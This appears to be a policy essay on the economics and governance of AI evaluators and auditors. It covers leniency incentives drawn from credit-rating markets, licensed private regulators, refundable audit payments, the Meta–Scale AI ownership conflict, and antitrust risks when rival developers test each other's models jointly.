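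The finding remains disputed. Whatever attracted Fitch to an industry could also have raised that industry's ratings, and *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the evidence in light of this problem. Becker and Milbourn had tried to rule it out, finding, for example, that Fitch's market share did not follow growth in borrowing and that accounting figures predicted defaults just as well in industries where Fitch had a large share. Their data cover only ordinary corporate bonds, not the complicated securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis.

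Competition has had better effects elsewhere. Becker and Milbourn cite a study by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, which found that the arrival of a second agency made insurance companies' ratings more informative. They also cite evidence that competition improves the work of analysts who forecast companies' results. Investors indirectly pay those analysts and soon find out whether a forecast was right.

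### What a good name is worth

In Lizzeri's model, certifiers compete by offering to reveal more information. Rating agencies can also compete by giving generous ratings, because the companies they rate are their customers. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes the remark that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends". Investors, for example, do not always object to generous ratings, since a downgrade reduces the value of bonds they already own.

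Whether an evaluator profits from leniency depends on how much it would lose if exposed. Suppose a lenient report brings in an extra 3 million, and exposure would put the evaluator out of business. Future profits count for 10% less with each year of delay, so a steady profit is worth about ten times its annual amount in today's money. More evaluators mean lower fees and fewer clients for each.

| Evaluators in the market | Annual profit of each | Value of future profits | Expected loss if exposure has a 10% chance | Expected loss if exposure has a 20% chance |
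|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 million | 100 million | 10 million | 20 million |
| 3 | 5 million | 50 million | 5 million | 10 million |
| 5 | 2 million | 20 million | 2 million | 4 million |

Leniency costs an evaluator more than the 3 million it brings in when there are two or three evaluators, but with five it is profitable unless the chance of exposure rises to 20%. Frequent re-checks raise that chance, so a market that has them can support more evaluators without making leniency profitable. If someone other than the developer assigns the evaluator, as in the Gujarat experiment, a lenient report wins no extra business, so the number of evaluators matters much less.

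Having too few evaluators can also weaken the pressure on them to protect their reputations. If only one team can test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, developers and regulators can't replace that team after a scandal.

The right number of AI evaluators depends on the type of evaluation. A rival can rerun a benchmark within days and publish a different score, so having dozens of benchmark testers poses little danger. If an evaluator wrongly concludes that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, years may pass before anyone learns of the error, as with a rating on a twenty-year bond. Adding evaluators of this kind is risky as long as developers choose which one to use.

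### Private regulators with a licence

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that private regulators compete for AI developers' business. The government would decide what outcome it wants and license several regulators to achieve it. Every developer would have to hire one, but could choose which one and switch later. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. To stop them from competing on leniency, the government would measure their results and suspend or revoke the licence of any that fell short. Clark works for Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies.

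The proposal's main example is testing whether a frontier model would help terrorists make biological weapons. The government would announce a date by which developers must have a contract with a licensed testing company. A panel of experts would judge applicants against the general principle that their work should justify high confidence that a model can resist the best known attacks. Over time, the panel could replace parts of that principle with measurable targets.

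Hadfield and Clark expect the fees to attract investors and engineers who would develop better tests than a government could. A private regulator could also get licences in several countries, so a developer might meet every country's requirements with one set of tests. The government would have to watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, and the regulators would have a reason to report rivals that cheat.

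Hadfield and Clark admit that the market may not work if only two or three companies make a particular kind of AI. Each private regulator needs several clients and must be at risk of losing them. With six frontier developers and three private regulators, each regulator would have two clients on average, and losing one would cost it half its income. The regulators could also collude, or one could become dominant. They suggest limits on market share and rules that make switching easier. But a developer that can switch easily can also threaten to leave, so making switching easier is safe only if the government is good at spotting leniency.

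That is the hardest condition to meet. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit rating agencies and Boeing as cases where governments relied on others to do the checking and then failed to supervise them. For a common harm such as traffic accidents, a government can count how many happen under each regulator. For catastrophes that have never happened, it would have to judge the quality of the tests themselves, which requires the expertise it was hoping to get from the regulators.

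AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a Connecticut pilot that allows the state to approve up to five verification organisations. Their certificates would help companies in court but not fully protect them from liability. The essay criticises this and similar schemes because developers would typically choose and pay their certifiers, and it proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead.

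*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which builds on Hadfield and Clark's proposal, predicts that AI agents will greatly increase what a small team can do. If that is right, an evaluator would need fewer staff and less income to survive, and the market could support more evaluators. The agents would also help developers, so evaluators would not necessarily catch up with them.

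### Paying auditors who find nothing

*Both eyes open* (Bova and colleagues, 2024) argues that a government would fail to get good auditors by rewarding them for every unsafe developer they catch, because good auditors deter unsafe behaviour and so would earn fewer rewards.

In the model, an auditor can invest in good methods, which catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, or do poor work that never catches one. After fees and costs, an auditor loses 1 unit per client by doing good work and breaks even by doing poor work. The government cannot tell good auditors from poor ones, but the companies can. Each company is always safe, always unsafe, or safe only when its auditor is good.

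The government can either pay auditors a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company they catch, or pay every auditor 1.2 per client and take the money back if it later discovers that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour. The table gives an auditor's average profit per client.

| What the company does | Good auditor, bounty | Poor auditor, bounty | Good auditor, refundable payment | Poor auditor, refundable payment |
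|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Poor auditing is always more profitable than good auditing under the bounty. Raising the bounty to 2 would let a good auditor earn 0.2 from a company that stayed unsafe, but once companies responded to good auditing by becoming safe, the auditor would have no bounty to collect. Under the refundable payment, good auditing is more profitable when companies respond to it, which is the case where an audit can change something.

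Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 auditors and 50 companies that copy their most successful peers. With bounties, hardly any auditors invested in good methods, and companies behaved much as they would have without audits. Many auditors did invest when they received refundable payments instead, and companies became safer. Some auditors still drifted back to poor work, because an auditor whose clients are all safe anyway can collect 1.2 without doing any work.

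Reducing the number of auditors to about ten did not change these results, but reducing the number of AI companies to about ten weakened the benefit. That is discouraging for frontier AI, which has fewer than ten leading developers in the United States. The payments can also slow down companies whose work carries little risk.

The scheme works only if the government later learns about unsafe behaviour that an auditor missed. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the kind of incident that would trigger a refund, but many failures are less visible. Gujarat's flat fees and re-checks worked in a similar way, and their success makes the simulation's result more believable.

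### Who could audit a frontier model today

Few organisations have examined a frontier model with much more access than customers get, and some of them, such as METR, work with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors without all the necessary skills should use subcontractors or form consortia. That would let more organisations offer a full audit, but it could hide a shortage of specialists. If five consortia hire the same biologists, developers can choose among the five, but any mistake those biologists make will appear in every consortium's audit.

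The four largest accounting firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, have the staff and money to change this. They can also buy the expertise they lack. Hadfield and Clark note that Deloitte acquired Gryphon Scientific in April 2024. Anthropic had hired Gryphon the year before to investigate whether its models could speed up the development of biological weapons. Such acquisitions give specialists the resources to take on more clients, but the specialists lose their independence and become part of firms that sell many other services.

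Rules on conflicts of interest could then leave a developer with very little choice of auditor. Suppose a developer uses one of the four firms to audit its accounts, another for tax advice and a third to help customers install its models. If those relationships disqualify a firm, only the fourth can audit the developer's AI.

### When a developer owns part of the evaluator

In June 2025 Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to work on Meta's own models (O'Brien, 2025). The deal gave Meta a 49% stake without voting rights, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Scale mainly prepared training data for developers, but the American government's testing institute had also chosen it as an independent evaluator.

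Other customers decided to leave Scale before knowing whether Meta would use its position. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) describes concern that Meta could gain insight into its rivals' plans. Google, Scale's largest client, also planned to leave, according to Verdict, which cited Reuters. Google paid Scale $150 million in 2024, about 17% of Scale's $870 million revenue, and had planned to spend $200 million in 2025.

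Meta's lack of votes did little to reassure these customers. A developer that owns nearly half of a supplier and employs its former chief executive may be able to influence the supplier without voting. Sacra's *Meta's acquihire-style Scale deal avoids scrutiny* says that Scale sold evaluation as well as training work to Meta's competitors, and that rival suppliers gained the business those competitors withdrew. These customers could leave because other companies prepare training data. A developer that lost confidence in one of the few evaluators of biological risk would have much more trouble finding a replacement.

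Ownership rules can miss this problem. The Illinois ban on financial interests between an auditor and its client would stop Meta from hiring an evaluator that it partly owned, but it does not clearly stop that evaluator from auditing OpenAI. In such an audit, the evaluator could learn the secrets of Meta's rival and would have a reason to be harsh. A better rule would bar an evaluator from auditing any frontier developer while another frontier developer owns a substantial part of the evaluator. Regulators could also require notice before a developer buys a stake in an evaluator, even a non-voting stake.

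### One auditor, several rivals

An evaluator that works for several developers may know when each plans to release its next model, what the model can do and how much it costs to run. Competition law generally forbids rivals to coordinate prices or output. Rivals can coordinate through a shared adviser as well as directly, even if the adviser doesn't intend it. For example, an evaluator that tells one developer "nobody else will be ready before March" gives that developer a reason to delay its own release.

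Evaluators can reduce this risk by using separate teams for competing developers and by keeping prices and release dates out of their files unless a test depends on them. METR already limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved. But separation is difficult for small organisations. An evaluator with twelve technical staff and four clients would have only three people per client, and none of them could use what colleagues had learned about another developer's model.

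A different danger of jointly written tests is that rivals can use a safety standard to exclude a competitor. *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a new safety device for boilers. An executive of a competing manufacturer sat on the society's committee and helped produce a letter suggesting that the device did not meet the society's safety code. The manufacturer's salespeople then used the letter to discourage customers from buying the device. The US Supreme Court held the society itself liable.

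AI developers could do the same thing less openly. They might agree on a test that requires expensive computing equipment, or one that suits the way their own models work. Leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a joint body to test models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). In the same week of September 2026, Elon Musk called for the leading American developers and three or four Chinese ones to test each other's models before release. Under his plan, competitors would see each other's unreleased products and their weaknesses directly, with no auditor in between.

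On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Public statements in favour of the same policy are usually weak evidence of an agreement. A joint rule to hold back a model until it passed a test would give a plaintiff much clearer evidence, although the companies could defend the rule by citing its safety benefits.

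Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Regulators could instead publish guidance on which conversations they consider lawful. This would not protect developers who also used those conversations to agree on prices. Private parties could still sue, however, so cautious companies might share too little.

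Joint testing would also be easier to defend in court if independent staff chose the tests, especially if they published the criteria and applied them to any developer on the same terms. Developers could report faults to these staff without discussing prices, customers or launch dates. A law that set the testing requirements would reduce the legal risk further, because developers would be obeying the government instead of making an agreement with one another.
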